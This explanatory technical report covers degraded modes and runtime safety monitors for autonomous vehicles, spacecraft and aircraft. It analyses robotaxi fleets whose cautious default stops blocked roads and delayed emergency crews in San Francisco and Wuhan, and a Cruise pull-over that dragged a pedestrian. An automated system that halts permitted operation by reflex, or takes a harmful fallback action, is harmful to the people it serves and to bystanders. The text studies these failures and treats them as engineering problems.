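If the backup fails at random once per 10,000 hours on average, the probability that it fails during a short mission is roughly the mission's length divided by 10,000 hours. For a 10-second pull-over, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. For an aircraft that needs three hours to reach another airport, it is 3 × 10⁻⁴, about a thousand times higher. If the planner needs the backup once per 1,000 hours, the road vehicle loses both planner and backup about once in 3.6 billion hours, and the aircraft about once in 3.3 million hours.

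This calculation assumes that the backup is working when it takes over. If it can also fail at the same rate while idle, and engineers check it every 100 hours, the chance that it has already failed averages 0.5%. That is about 18,000 times the chance of a failure during the pull-over. To make the two risks equal, the vehicle would have to check its backup about every 20 seconds, so a cheap backup needs an automatic self-test.

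A design fault in the backup does not depend on the length of the mission either. The software may steer towards a ditch whenever there is snow on the verge, however short the pull-over. Testers therefore have to count pull-overs instead of hours, but short missions let them complete more tests in the same time. By the 3/n bound, 3,000 successful pull-overs show that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 fail. They take a little over eight hours of driving, while 3,000 three-hour diversions would take 9,000 hours of flying. The pull-overs must still start in a representative mix of places, including tunnels and the middle lane of a motorway.

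### Designing degraded modes

A vehicle that pulls over after every minor fault will leave many parcels undelivered. *Graceful degradation* is a design method that aims to make each further fault cost only a little capability. Engineers list the vehicle's functions, work out what depends on each one, and decide what the vehicle can still do without it. Part of the list for a delivery vehicle might look like this:

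| Lost function | What depends on it | Capability left |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | New orders and help from an operator | Finish the current round and return |
| Rear camera | Reversing | Deliver wherever the vehicle can leave forwards |
| Long-range LiDAR | Stopping in time at higher speeds | Deliver on slow streets |
| Lane detection | Turning, overtaking and staying in lane | Pull over |

The list grows quickly when functions can fail together. *Robust Self-Configuring Embedded Systems*, a set of slides that uses a lift as its example, represents each configuration of a system as a string of bits and assigns it a utility, a measure of how useful the system still is. If each bit records whether one component works, a system with n components has 2ⁿ configurations. For graceful degradation, the slides say that many configurations should be valid and that configurations differing by only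 a few bits should have similar utility. A lift that stops running when a floor display fails would violate the second condition.

A system with 100 components has about 10³⁰ configurations, far too many to examine. The proposed solution is to trace which components exchange data in the software, group them into subsystems, and rule out configurations that lack a necessary sensor or motor. If 100 components form ten subsystems of ten, and each subsystem affects the others only through its output, engineers can examine 1,024 configurations per subsystem, or 10,240 in all. They then have to check how the subsystems' outputs combine.

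Some functions can also stand in for others. Shelton and Koopman call this "alternative functionality" and propose it for cases where a dedicated backup is not feasible. For example, a lift whose call buttons have failed could stop at every floor. Shelton and Koopman simulated a lift with such substitutes in some of its subsystems, and it tolerated many combinations of component failures that stopped the original design. A delivery vehicle whose camera for reading house numbers has failed might use satellite positioning instead, although it would sometimes go to the wrong door.

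#### Ability graphs

The tables above describe a vehicle at the design stage. To choose a degraded mode on the road, the vehicle also needs a current estimate of what it can do. Nolte and colleagues begin with a *skill graph*, a diagram whose nodes are activities, such as following a lane, and whose arrows connect each activity to those it depends on. During operation, software attaches a rating to each node for how well the vehicle is performing that activity, which turns the diagram into an *ability graph*. (The vocabulary is unsettled. Nolte and colleagues correct an earlier paper in which a translation error swapped "skill" and "ability".)

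The roadworks vehicle must stay at least 0.28 metres from the lane marking on its left. Following the hard shoulder depends on the steering controller, so the controller may not overshoot by more than 0.28 metres. The controller depends on the estimated distance to the marking, so the monitor tracks how uncertain that estimate is. If heavy rain makes the marking hard to detect, the uncertainty rises, and the graph lowers the rating of every ability that depends on the estimate. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) surveys designs in which a central decision module uses such a graph to select suitable behaviour.

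The ratings are hard to combine. If lane following depends on five inputs, four rated at 100% and lane detection at 0%, their average is 80%, even though the vehicle cannot stay in its lane. Taking the lowest rating avoids this error but ignores redundancy. A vehicle with a broken camera, for example, may still detect obstacles well with LiDAR. Nolte and colleagues weight each measurement and record which measurements went into each combined rating, so that the software does not count related ones twice. They describe choosing meaningful measurements as a subject of ongoing research.

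The graphs can also be incomplete. Experts build them by hand with few guidelines, and errors arise when the vehicle's intended operating conditions change, according to *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* (Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues, 2021). The paper proposes storing the experts' knowledge in a database and generating the graphs from it. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that the required level of performance also depends on the situation. For example, a detection range that is ample in a car park may be too short on a main road. *How to Drive* (2024) found no graph that covered all the abilities a vehicle needs on public roads, because earlier researchers had derived theirs from particular scenarios. A vehicle that relies on such a graph could lose an ability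 that the graph omits.

### Performability

Each degraded mode costs money to build and test, so engineers need to know how much of the mission it saves. *On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems* (Meyer, 1980) argues that engineers have to evaluate performance and reliability together if a system's performance can degrade. The paper introduces a combined measure called *performability*, which relies on a "capability function" to convert the behaviour of the system's parts into the result that matters to the user.

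Consider a drone that has an hour of battery life and needs all of it to survey a 100-hectare field with two cameras. With one camera, it covers ground at half the rate. If its navigation degrades, it returns immediately with the data it has collected, and if it crashes, it loses all its data. Suppose that at most one fault occurs per flight and that it is equally likely at any moment.

| State at the end of the flight | Probability | Average share of the field surveyed | Contribution |
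|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| One camera lost | 6% | 75% | 4.5% |
| Returned early | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Crashed | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 96%, so the drone surveys 96 hectares on average, although it completes only 90% of its flights. The time of the fault makes a large difference. If a camera fails after 15 minutes, the drone surveys 25 hectares before the fault and 37.5 after it, for a total of 62.5. If the camera fails after 45 minutes, the total is 87.5 hectares.

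An average does not show this spread. In *Closed-Form Solutions of Performability*, Meyer (1981) therefore evaluates performability through the probability distribution of a chosen performance variable, here the area surveyed. The drone has about a 94% chance of surveying at least 75 hectares. That figure includes all flights without a fault, half of those that lose a camera, and a quarter of those that return early.

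The best design depends on how much the customer values a partial result. Suppose a second drone has sturdier parts but no degraded modes. It completes 95% of its flights and returns no data from the rest, so it surveys 95 hectares on average, one fewer than the first drone. A farmer looking for dry patches might prefer the first drone, but a customer who needs a map of the whole field would get one from 95% of the second drone's flights and only 90% of the first's.

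Hitt, Bridgman and Robinson evaluated the method for NASA in *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Aircraft Computing Systems* and found that it took significantly longer to learn than fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to combinations of component faults. The extra effort makes more sense for a delivery round or a survey, where a partial result may be useful, than for a component that either works or fails. Both methods need realistic fault probabilities.

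### Safe mode in spacecraft

Operating records can supply such probabilities, and those for interplanetary spacecraft go back decades. After a serious fault, a spacecraft normally enters *safe mode*, in which it survives but stops its mission. It switches off non-essential equipment and turns to an attitude in which it has enough power, stays at a safe temperature and can receive commands. It then waits for controllers on Earth to diagnose the problem.

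In 2018, Travis Imken and colleagues at JPL published the first statistical study of safe-mode entries, covering 240 events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey fitted curves to the same data in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (2019). The average time between events was 245 days, and the average recovery took 56 hours. About three quarters of recoveries ended within 72 hours. In the better-fitting of their two recovery models, about 5% of recoveries belonged to a separate group that took around nine days.

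The curve for the time between events is a Weibull distribution, in which the probability of an event within t days of the last one is

1 − exp[−(t/θ)^β],

with θ = 228 days and β = 0.87. Because β is below 1, the risk is highest just after an event and then falls. The curve gives a 16% chance of another safe mode within 30 days, compared with 12% if events occurred at a constant rate with the same average. Repeated faults could be one reason. JPL's *Rebooting Resembles February Event* (2009) reports that the computer on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter rebooted unexpectedly on 3 June 2009, in a similar way to an event 100 days earlier. If both had the same cause, they were not independent, although the statistical models assume that all events are.

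Losing 56 hours every 245 days comes to just under 1% of a mission. To estimate how much time an unlucky mission could lose, Pujari and colleagues simulated a proposed six-year Mars orbiter a million times with each of three models. The orbiter had contact with Earth only every three days, so controllers could take days to discover a fault. In 99.7% of the simulated missions, the orbiter lost no more than 82 to 85 days, or 3.7% to 3.9% of its time, depending on the model.

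The models gave about the same total for the orbiter's lost time but differed on the number and length of outages. At the same percentile, the two Weibull models gave 19 events and a longest outage of about 13 days, while a machine-learning model gave 11 events and a longest outage of almost 18 days. The total may matter most for an orbiter that relays data, but one long outage could ruin a mission with a deadline.

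All these figures pool data from very different spacecraft. One Mars mission in the database had an event every 186 days on average and took 76 hours to recover, so the overall averages would be too optimistic for it. The records also lack some recovery times. Pujari and colleagues had not yet compared their simulations with the time each of the 21 missions actually lost.

### When safe mode would cost the mission

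The timing of a safe mode can matter more than its length. SatNews' *NASA’s Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reports that Juno entered safe mode during its 71st close approach to Jupiter. It recovered and could still make observations on later orbits. But a spacecraft arriving at a planet has only one chance to fire its engine and enter orbit. If safe mode switches off the engine, the spacecraft flies past the planet, and recovering 56 hours later is too late to enter orbit.

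Engineers suspend safe mode on some spacecraft during critical manoeuvres, so that the computer continues through faults that would normally stop it. *A Risk-Aware Architecture for Resilient Spacecraft Operations*, by McGhan, Murray and colleagues, gives the example of Cassini's entry into orbit around Saturn. Cassini calculated on board how much the engine had changed its orbital energy, so that it could complete the manoeuvre even if its systems rebooted or failed. A simple timer would be less robust, because an interrupted burn has to last longer to make up for the lost thrust.

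Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault during the burn, and that a spacecraft that continues through the fault survives half the time. Continuing would lose 0.5% of missions, whereas entering safe mode would lose 1%. During the cruise before arrival, continuing through the same fault would still risk the spacecraft, while entering safe mode would lose only a few days. Testers therefore have to check two opposite responses to the same fault, as well as the moments when the spacecraft switches between them. They can test the burn by interrupting a simulation at many points and checking that the spacecraft resumes correctly each time.

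#### Planning for lost thrust

With electric engines, this problem can last months instead of hours. These engines use little propellant but produce much less thrust than chemical engines, so Pujari (2018) expects them to run for weeks or months at a time (*A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*). If the spacecraft enters safe mode during such a period, it causes a *missed thrust event*. The outcome depends on how much time and fuel remain, and in some cases the whole mission is lost (*Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories*, 2024). The risk is greatest before a manoeuvre that must happen at a particular moment, such as a flyby.

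Recent planning methods account for engine outages when choosing the original route, so the spacecraft can still correct its course after losing thrust. *Low-thrust Interplanetary Trajectories with Missed Thrust Events* (2025) gives an example in which the engine has a 59% chance of running without an outage. A plan that reached its target only if nothing failed would miss in 41% of missions. The paper's method lets mission designers set the required probability of reaching the target, and the paper calculates solutions for several values.

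A planner cannot examine every possible outage. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) studies a case in which about 90% of missed-thrust scenarios involved a single outage, so it is reasonable to concentrate on those. To keep the calculation manageable, the paper lets outages start at no more than three points, near the beginning, middle and end of the transfer. These points cover very different parts of the route, but a trajectory that is robust to outages starting there may not be robust to outages starting in between.

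*Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) models a spacecraft that needs regular corrections to stay in orbit around a point where the gravity of two bodies and the orbital motion balance. The model switches at random between full control and no control. Engineers set the constant rate of outages by specifying the time within which an outage has a 90% chance of starting. A time of 600 days gives a rate of one outage per 261 days.

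A constant rate simplifies the mathematics but fits the safe-mode records poorly, because in those records another event is more likely soon after the last one. The model could therefore underestimate the chance of two outages close together, with little time between them for the spacecraft to correct its orbit. The model also has only two modes, so it can't represent a thruster that still works at half power.

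#### Replanning instead of waiting

McGhan and colleagues want spacecraft to continue through most faults without waiting for Earth. Like Remote Agent, their proposed software works from goals. One part estimates which components still work, another handles familiar faults with prepared responses, and a third makes a new plan if those responses fail. Controllers also limit the total risk, so a rover with two scientific targets might keep its distance from the less valuable one in order to approach the other more closely. The rover would enter safe mode only if it had a high risk of failing its goals without help.

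The demonstration ran an early version of the software, with placeholders for some parts, on a simulated Mars rover and a simulated laboratory robot. It showed that the parts can work together, but did not measure how many real safe-mode entries the software would prevent. If it prevented half of them, an average mission would gain only about 0.5% of its time. The gain could be much larger for a spacecraft that must thrust for months, if the new planner did not introduce comparable faults.

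### Why degraded modes are hard to test

A vehicle seldom uses its degraded modes, so ordinary operation provides little evidence about them. Suppose a delivery vehicle spends one hour in every 1,000 driving without its long-range LiDAR. A record of 3,000 failure-free hours includes only three hours in that mode, so the 3/n bound allows a failure rate there as high as one per hour. Testers have to disable the LiDAR and run enough missions without it to support a separate estimate.

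Degraded modes also combine. A vehicle that can lose any of 20 functions has 20 single losses, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. At 100 test missions each, the single losses need 2,000 missions, the pairs 19,000 and the sets of three 114,000. If each function fails independently on 1% of missions, three or more fail together on only about 0.1%. Engineers could then test only the single losses and pairs, and have the vehicle pull over after any third loss. This plan depends on functions failing independently, but one low battery could disable five at once.

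Two faults together can be worse than either alone. A vehicle without its rear camera can avoid reversing, and one with a weak steering motor can avoid tight turns, but a vehicle with both faults may be unable to leave a narrow street in either direction. Testing each fault alone would not reveal this, so the planner has to check the vehicle's remaining abilities before it enters the street.

The planner may also lack information about which capabilities the vehicle has lost. Suppose worn brakes reduce the vehicle's maximum deceleration from 5 to 2.5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, its stopping distance rises from 10 to 20 metres. If only the safety layer receives the new deceleration value, the planner keeps proposing speeds that the safety layer rejects, and the override rate rises. If neither receives it, the safety layer may approve a speed from which the vehicle cannot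 stop in time. Giving the planner and the safety layer the same brake estimate solves the first problem but creates a possible common-cause failure, since one wrong estimate would cause errors in both.

Old data can hide a fault in a similar way. If a LiDAR unit freezes and the planner accepts its last reading as current, the street ahead can appear empty after a child has stepped into it. Koopman and Wagner describe tests that send corrupted or invalid data between parts of a robot's software. The tests exposed programs that accepted out-of-date data or failed when the clock jumped. They report that such tests commonly find defects that extensive field testing has missed, and can show where a system lacks redundancy it needs.

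A vehicle may fail a test after a fault because the planner handled the reduced ability badly or because it lacked accurate information about the change. Testers can distinguish these causes by running the same mission twice with each fault, once with an accurate report to the planner and once without. If the vehicle completes the mission only with the report, engineers should improve the monitoring. If it fails both times, they need a better planner for that degraded mode or a simpler failover mission.

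## Robotaxis and aircraft in service

Engineers usually test responses to faults one vehicle at a time. But a robotaxi company runs hundreds of cars with the same software in the same city, and those cars depend on the same traffic lights, mobile networks and support staff. Since December 2025, large numbers of robotaxis have stopped together in San Francisco and in Wuhan. In fighter aircraft, by contrast, the automatic safety system acts for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot.

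### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco. On a Saturday afternoon, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Smart Cities Dive, the main outage began at 1:09 pm and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak two hours later.

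Waymo's software treats a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. If the software's confidence is low, it sends an employee a request to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer. The employee gives advice but does not steer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment.

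Two documents filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi services, make it possible to reconstruct the day. One is Waymo's own account (2026). The other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also covers the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
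| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car blocking a street near a fire; one is still on hold at 5:53 |
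| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives most of its reports of stuck cars |

Suspending the service stopped new rides but did not clear the cars from the streets. Cars that needed advice were waiting in a queue, and so were the people calling to have cars moved. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on the line. SFMTA believes they were on hold for most of that time.

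Experts quoted by Axios suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the staff. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention a lost connection. Either cause would leave a car waiting at a junction. The surge in requests does not explain every blocked road, because the firefighters at the substation met a stationary car more than two hours before it. Philip Koopman, who helped propose the monitor/actuator pair, told Fortune that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

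### From one cautious car to a blocked city

A simple queue shows how quickly this kind of caution can stop a fleet. Suppose 800 cars share ten employees, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together, the employees can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request about once an hour, so the fleet sends roughly 13 a minute and the answers come promptly.

Now suppose that dark signals make each car ask again after six minutes of driving. The staff still release 20 cars a minute, so only about 120 cars are moving at any moment. The other 680 wait an average of 34 minutes each, even though no car has made a dangerous decision and no employee has slowed down.

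The real numbers are not public. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo declined at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars. But the example fits Waymo's statement that the checks had worked well in smaller outages. Waiting times stay short until requests exceed what the staff can answer, and then they rise steeply, so success in small outages is weak evidence of how the checks will work in a large one.

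A test of a single car would not reveal the problem, because an employee would always be free to answer its request. Even long records of every car, examined separately, might not reveal it. Suppose each of the 800 cars is stuck 0.3% of the time, or about 26 hours in a year of continuous service. If the cars get stuck independently, two or three are stuck at any moment, and a few tow trucks can deal with them. If they all get stuck during the same 26 hours, the whole fleet blocks the streets for more than a day. Any one car's log could be identical in both cases. The same dependence between failures makes it unsafe to multiply probabilities, but here it links hundreds of copies of one vehicle.

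Testers can look for such failures by simulating the whole fleet and a limited number of staff, then removing something that all the cars need. They can also rehearse emergencies with people. Koopman suggested mock disaster drills with city officials at Waymo's test sites. In October 2025, two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and his co-authors proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies.

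### Four counts of the same day

In its first public account, Waymo reported that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The company did not define success, so the count may include cars that waited ten minutes for an answer before crossing. It also did not report how many attempts went badly. Later disclosures included other counts.

| Count | Source | What it leaves out |
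|---|---|---|
| More than 7,000 dark signals crossed | Waymo | Waiting times and failed attempts |
| 1,593 stops of at least two minutes | Waymo | Shorter stops, and how long the counted ones lasted |
| 63 cars retrieved by hand | SFCTA | How long each one blocked the road, if it did |
| 42 reported incidents | SFMTA | Stuck cars that nobody reported |

The 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area made the 1,593 stops between noon and 11 pm, an average of nearly two per car. The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused stops with cars. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. The number of stops therefore does not measure how many cars got stuck at dark signals.

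Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. This is a good result for mission continuation only if most stops were short, say three minutes rather than forty. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

SFMTA found 42 separate incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved stationary Waymo cars blocking public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. The true number of incidents is higher because staff put running the service ahead of writing reports. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move a car themselves, while the city documented at least four.

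### What Waymo changed

Waymo's filing describes two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond earlier. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. If the cars in the queue above went back to asking once an hour, they would start moving again without any extra employees.

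Because of the second change, the planner now makes some decisions without a check by an employee. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives figures for how often an employee told a car to wait, so outsiders cannot estimate how many mistakes these checks used to prevent. The employees also make mistakes. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a secondary account, reports a case from the US National Transportation Safety Board in which a remote employee told a robotaxi to pass a school bus that had its lights flashing.

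San Francisco has asked the CPUC to work with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to require emergency plans that cover more than blackouts and suit the size of each fleet, and to make companies test those plans with city agencies. Waymo argued that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC's proceeding to address. The city's case is stronger, because its records describe an earlier problem during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers had to call Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

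Crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures caused the next large stall, trapping around a dozen Waymo cars after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Some stood so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them. The safety proofs assume that a vehicle can stand still forever, but a stationary robotaxi still uses power, so stopping as a fallback can eventually leave it unable to continue.

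### Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes cars stopped in the middle lane of elevated ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

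The police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. A July column, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, that this triggered a fallback that stopped each car where it was, and that several following drivers then hit stationary cars from behind. Nobody has confirmed this. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported later in July that neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause.

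If the column is right, the fallback worked as intended in every car. Stopping is reasonable when one car loses its connection on a quiet street. On a fast road, it exposes the passengers to a collision from behind, and when a whole fleet loses a shared connection, the stopped cars block several roads at once. In a test that cut the connection to one car on a closed track, the car could have stopped safely and passed.

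The mission loss went far beyond the stranded cars. Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan, and in April Chinese regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, which also affected companies whose cars had been running normally. An industry-wide review ended in late June. On 3 August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that passengers could again order the cars in three districts. The July column adds that a draft national standard would require a car's own software to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. This would remove one common cause of failure, but the onboard software would have to do more, and developers would have to verify or test it.

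A single car's mistake can also halt a fleet. After one Waymo car encountered a flooded road in San Antonio in 2026, the company recalled its software and temporarily suspended service. The precaution was sensible, but an availability estimate based on faults in individual cars would not include the resulting downtime.

### A fallback action that caused harm

Robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan caused problems by stopping in the road, but pulling over is not always safer. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then tried to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her along the road. The manoeuvre was a failover mission, but the car would have done less harm by staying where it was.

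Pulling over is safe when a car has a failed sensor and a clear path to the kerb, but not when a person is under the car. The software therefore has to distinguish the two situations just after a collision, when its model of its surroundings may be least accurate. Thousands of successful pull-overs from ordinary traffic would not test this, so testers would have to start some runs immediately after a simulated impact, with an obstacle the car's sensors cannot detect.

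Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Always stopping is therefore unsafe on a ring road, and always pulling over is unsafe after some collisions. A safety layer that chooses between them needs information about the road and about what has just happened, so it is harder to verify.

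### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The right response is easier to choose for the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), because climbing is nearly always correct when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began installing the system in autumn 2014. Here the mission layer is a human pilot. The safety layer predicts an imminent ground collision, rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, and pulls up.

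Its developers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions.

The system's purpose comes last in the ranking because pilots fly safely nearly all the time, so even at a low error rate, false alarms would outnumber real emergencies. Suppose a fleet flies 200,000 hours a year and, without the system, two of its aircraft would hit the ground in that time. A system that made one unwanted recovery per 1,000 hours would interrupt pilots 200 times a year to prevent those two crashes. Some of the interruptions could be dangerous, for example in close formation. The ranking therefore implies that the system should leave the pilot in control when its data are doubtful.

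To avoid impeding the pilot, the system waits until almost the last moment a recovery can succeed. Hook and Skoog outline the calculation in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. The software estimates the aircraft's escape path, compares it with the terrain, allows for uncertainty in both, and works out how much time remains before it must act.

A simplified dive shows why the delay matters. An aircraft at speed V that pulls up with a constant acceleration a follows a circle of radius V²/a. If it starts in a dive at angle θ, it loses (V²/a)(1 − cos θ) in height before it is level. At 200 metres per second, 40 metres per second squared and 45 degrees, that is 293 metres. If the aircraft first takes a second to roll to wings level, it loses another 141 metres. The system therefore has to act at 434 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors.

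If a pilot plans to pull out of this dive at 500 metres, a system that waits until 434 metres does not interfere. One that acts two seconds earlier, at 717 metres, would override the pilot on every such dive. Waiting reduces overrides but leaves less room for error in the system's terrain map or its estimate of the aircraft's performance.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a recovery in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average rate of that descent, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in a little over three seconds.

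Hook and Skoog credit the system with nine lives saved in service. Each save is good evidence that the safety layer can work in a real emergency, and also that the primary control had failed. Hook and Skoog do not give the number of flight hours or unwanted activations. The nine saves therefore show how well the system met its third requirement in those cases, but not how well it met the first two, which rank higher.

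Several features protect the F-16's mission better than a robotaxi's. The override lasts seconds, the aircraft keeps flying, and a conscious pilot can continue the task. Nobody on the ground has to approve the next move, so no queue of requests can form. An error in the fleet's shared terrain map could still affect many aircraft, but only when they flew over the location of the error. The comparison is limited because the F-16 returns control to a trained person, while a robotaxi returns it to the same planner that was driving when the problem arose.

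A robotaxi has no requirement equivalent to "do not impede" if its designers count every stop as safe. If they had treated obstructing a junction as a harm, a long wait at a dark signal would have been a failure in testing, even without a collision.

### Several monitors with ranked priorities

Auto GCAS guards against one hazard, but an unmanned aircraft also has to avoid other aircraft, stay within permitted airspace and find somewhere to land if its engine fails. NASA extended the F-16 work to such aircraft in the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which gives each hazard its own monitor. Hook and Skoog prefer this to a single "mother of all" monitor because several simple programs are more robust and easier to verify than one complex program.

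EVAA's monitors can request incompatible manoeuvres, so each sends its request with a rating of the consequence the manoeuvre is meant to prevent. A component that NASA calls the Moral Compass selects the request with the highest consequence. Its rules of behaviour cover when safety should take priority over the mission and when human life should take priority over the vehicle.

Suppose a small aircraft loses its engine while inspecting a pipeline near the edge of its permitted area. The forced-landing monitor requests a glide to an empty field beyond the boundary. The boundary monitor requests a turn back, which would bring the aircraft down among houses. Hitting people is worse than leaving the permitted area, so the aircraft glides to the field. A fixed rule never to cross the boundary would have turned it towards the houses.

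EVAA also handles faults in its own inputs. An integrity manager checks the health of the system and whether the sensor data are consistent with one another. A second switch determines what happens when that integrity degrades, so that the safety monitors can keep working in an emergency. The monitors request a manoeuvre, and another component translates it into commands for an existing autopilot. An in-flight replanner can also choose a new route so that the aircraft need not abandon its task.

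The ranking also needs testing, because the manoeuvre it selects may create a hazard that another monitor guards against, even if engineers have verified every monitor alone. For example, a climb away from a hill may lead towards another aircraft. Six monitors form 15 pairs, and testers need scenarios in which both monitors in a pair raise an alarm together. The choice of manoeuvre also depends on the consequence ratings, which are the designers' judgements, so a verified program can still apply a badly chosen rating.

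Hook and Skoog describe the structure and a 115-pound research aircraft that carries it, but report no failure rates or mission results. The F-16 system saved the nine lives. That is evidence for a simple monitor with a reliable escape manoeuvre, but much weaker evidence for a system that has to choose among several manoeuvres.

### Who counts the safe stops

A cautious stop is usually harder to establish than a crash because it leaves no damage, and until recently robotaxi companies in California did not have to report such stops in detail. CPUC (2024) announced a new duty to report "stoppage events", with the same two-minute threshold that Waymo later used to count stops for the blackout. Shorter stops fall below the threshold, including a 110-second stop in front of a fire engine.

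Reporting data to a regulator also does not make it public. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Three weeks later the company released the figure of 1,593, but it called the disclosure voluntary and maintained that its regular stoppage data are confidential. SFMTA therefore still has no access to the durations and locations, which the city needs to find out whether stops cluster near hospitals, fire stations or bus routes.

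This selection affects any estimate of how well the planners work. A company that publishes crashes per million miles can show an excellent record even if its cars stop often, because each stop may prevent a crash and public tables don't include stops. Auto GCAS has the opposite gap, since its overrides become public mainly when they save somebody. To compare the two, analysts would need every override, the hours of operation, and what the vehicle did next. For a fleet, they would also need the largest number of vehicles stuck at once. Waymo's filing gives the total number of stops on 20 December but not that maximum, and Baidu has published neither figure for Wuhan.

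## What standards ask of the untrusted layer

Regulators receive stoppage reports only once vehicles are in service. Before then, the evidence a developer must provide about a planner depends largely on which standard applies. The aviation standard for run-time assurance puts nearly all its requirements on the safety layer. European guidance on machine learning expects a learned component to meet the full rigour of its own assurance level, even if it is only part of a larger system.

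### The five components of ASTM F3269

ASTM International first published F3269 in 2017, for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of manned aircraft. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to *design-time assurance*, in which engineers collect evidence about each component's requirements, code and tests before the aircraft flies.

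Suppose a drone delivers parcels and has to stay inside a permitted area. The standard divides its control system into five components:

- The *complex function* is the part that engineers have not assured, here the learned planner. It can also be a bought-in program whose source code is unavailable, or a person.
- The *input manager* checks sensor data before the rest of the safety layer uses them. If the satellite receiver shows a jump of 50 metres in a second while the airspeed sensor reads 15 metres per second, it can reject the position.
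- The *safety monitor* watches the planner, the drone's behaviour, or both, and decides which component should be in control.
- The *switch* carries out that decision and passes on exactly one set of commands.
- The *recovery function* supplies the fallback action, such as stopping to hover or landing.

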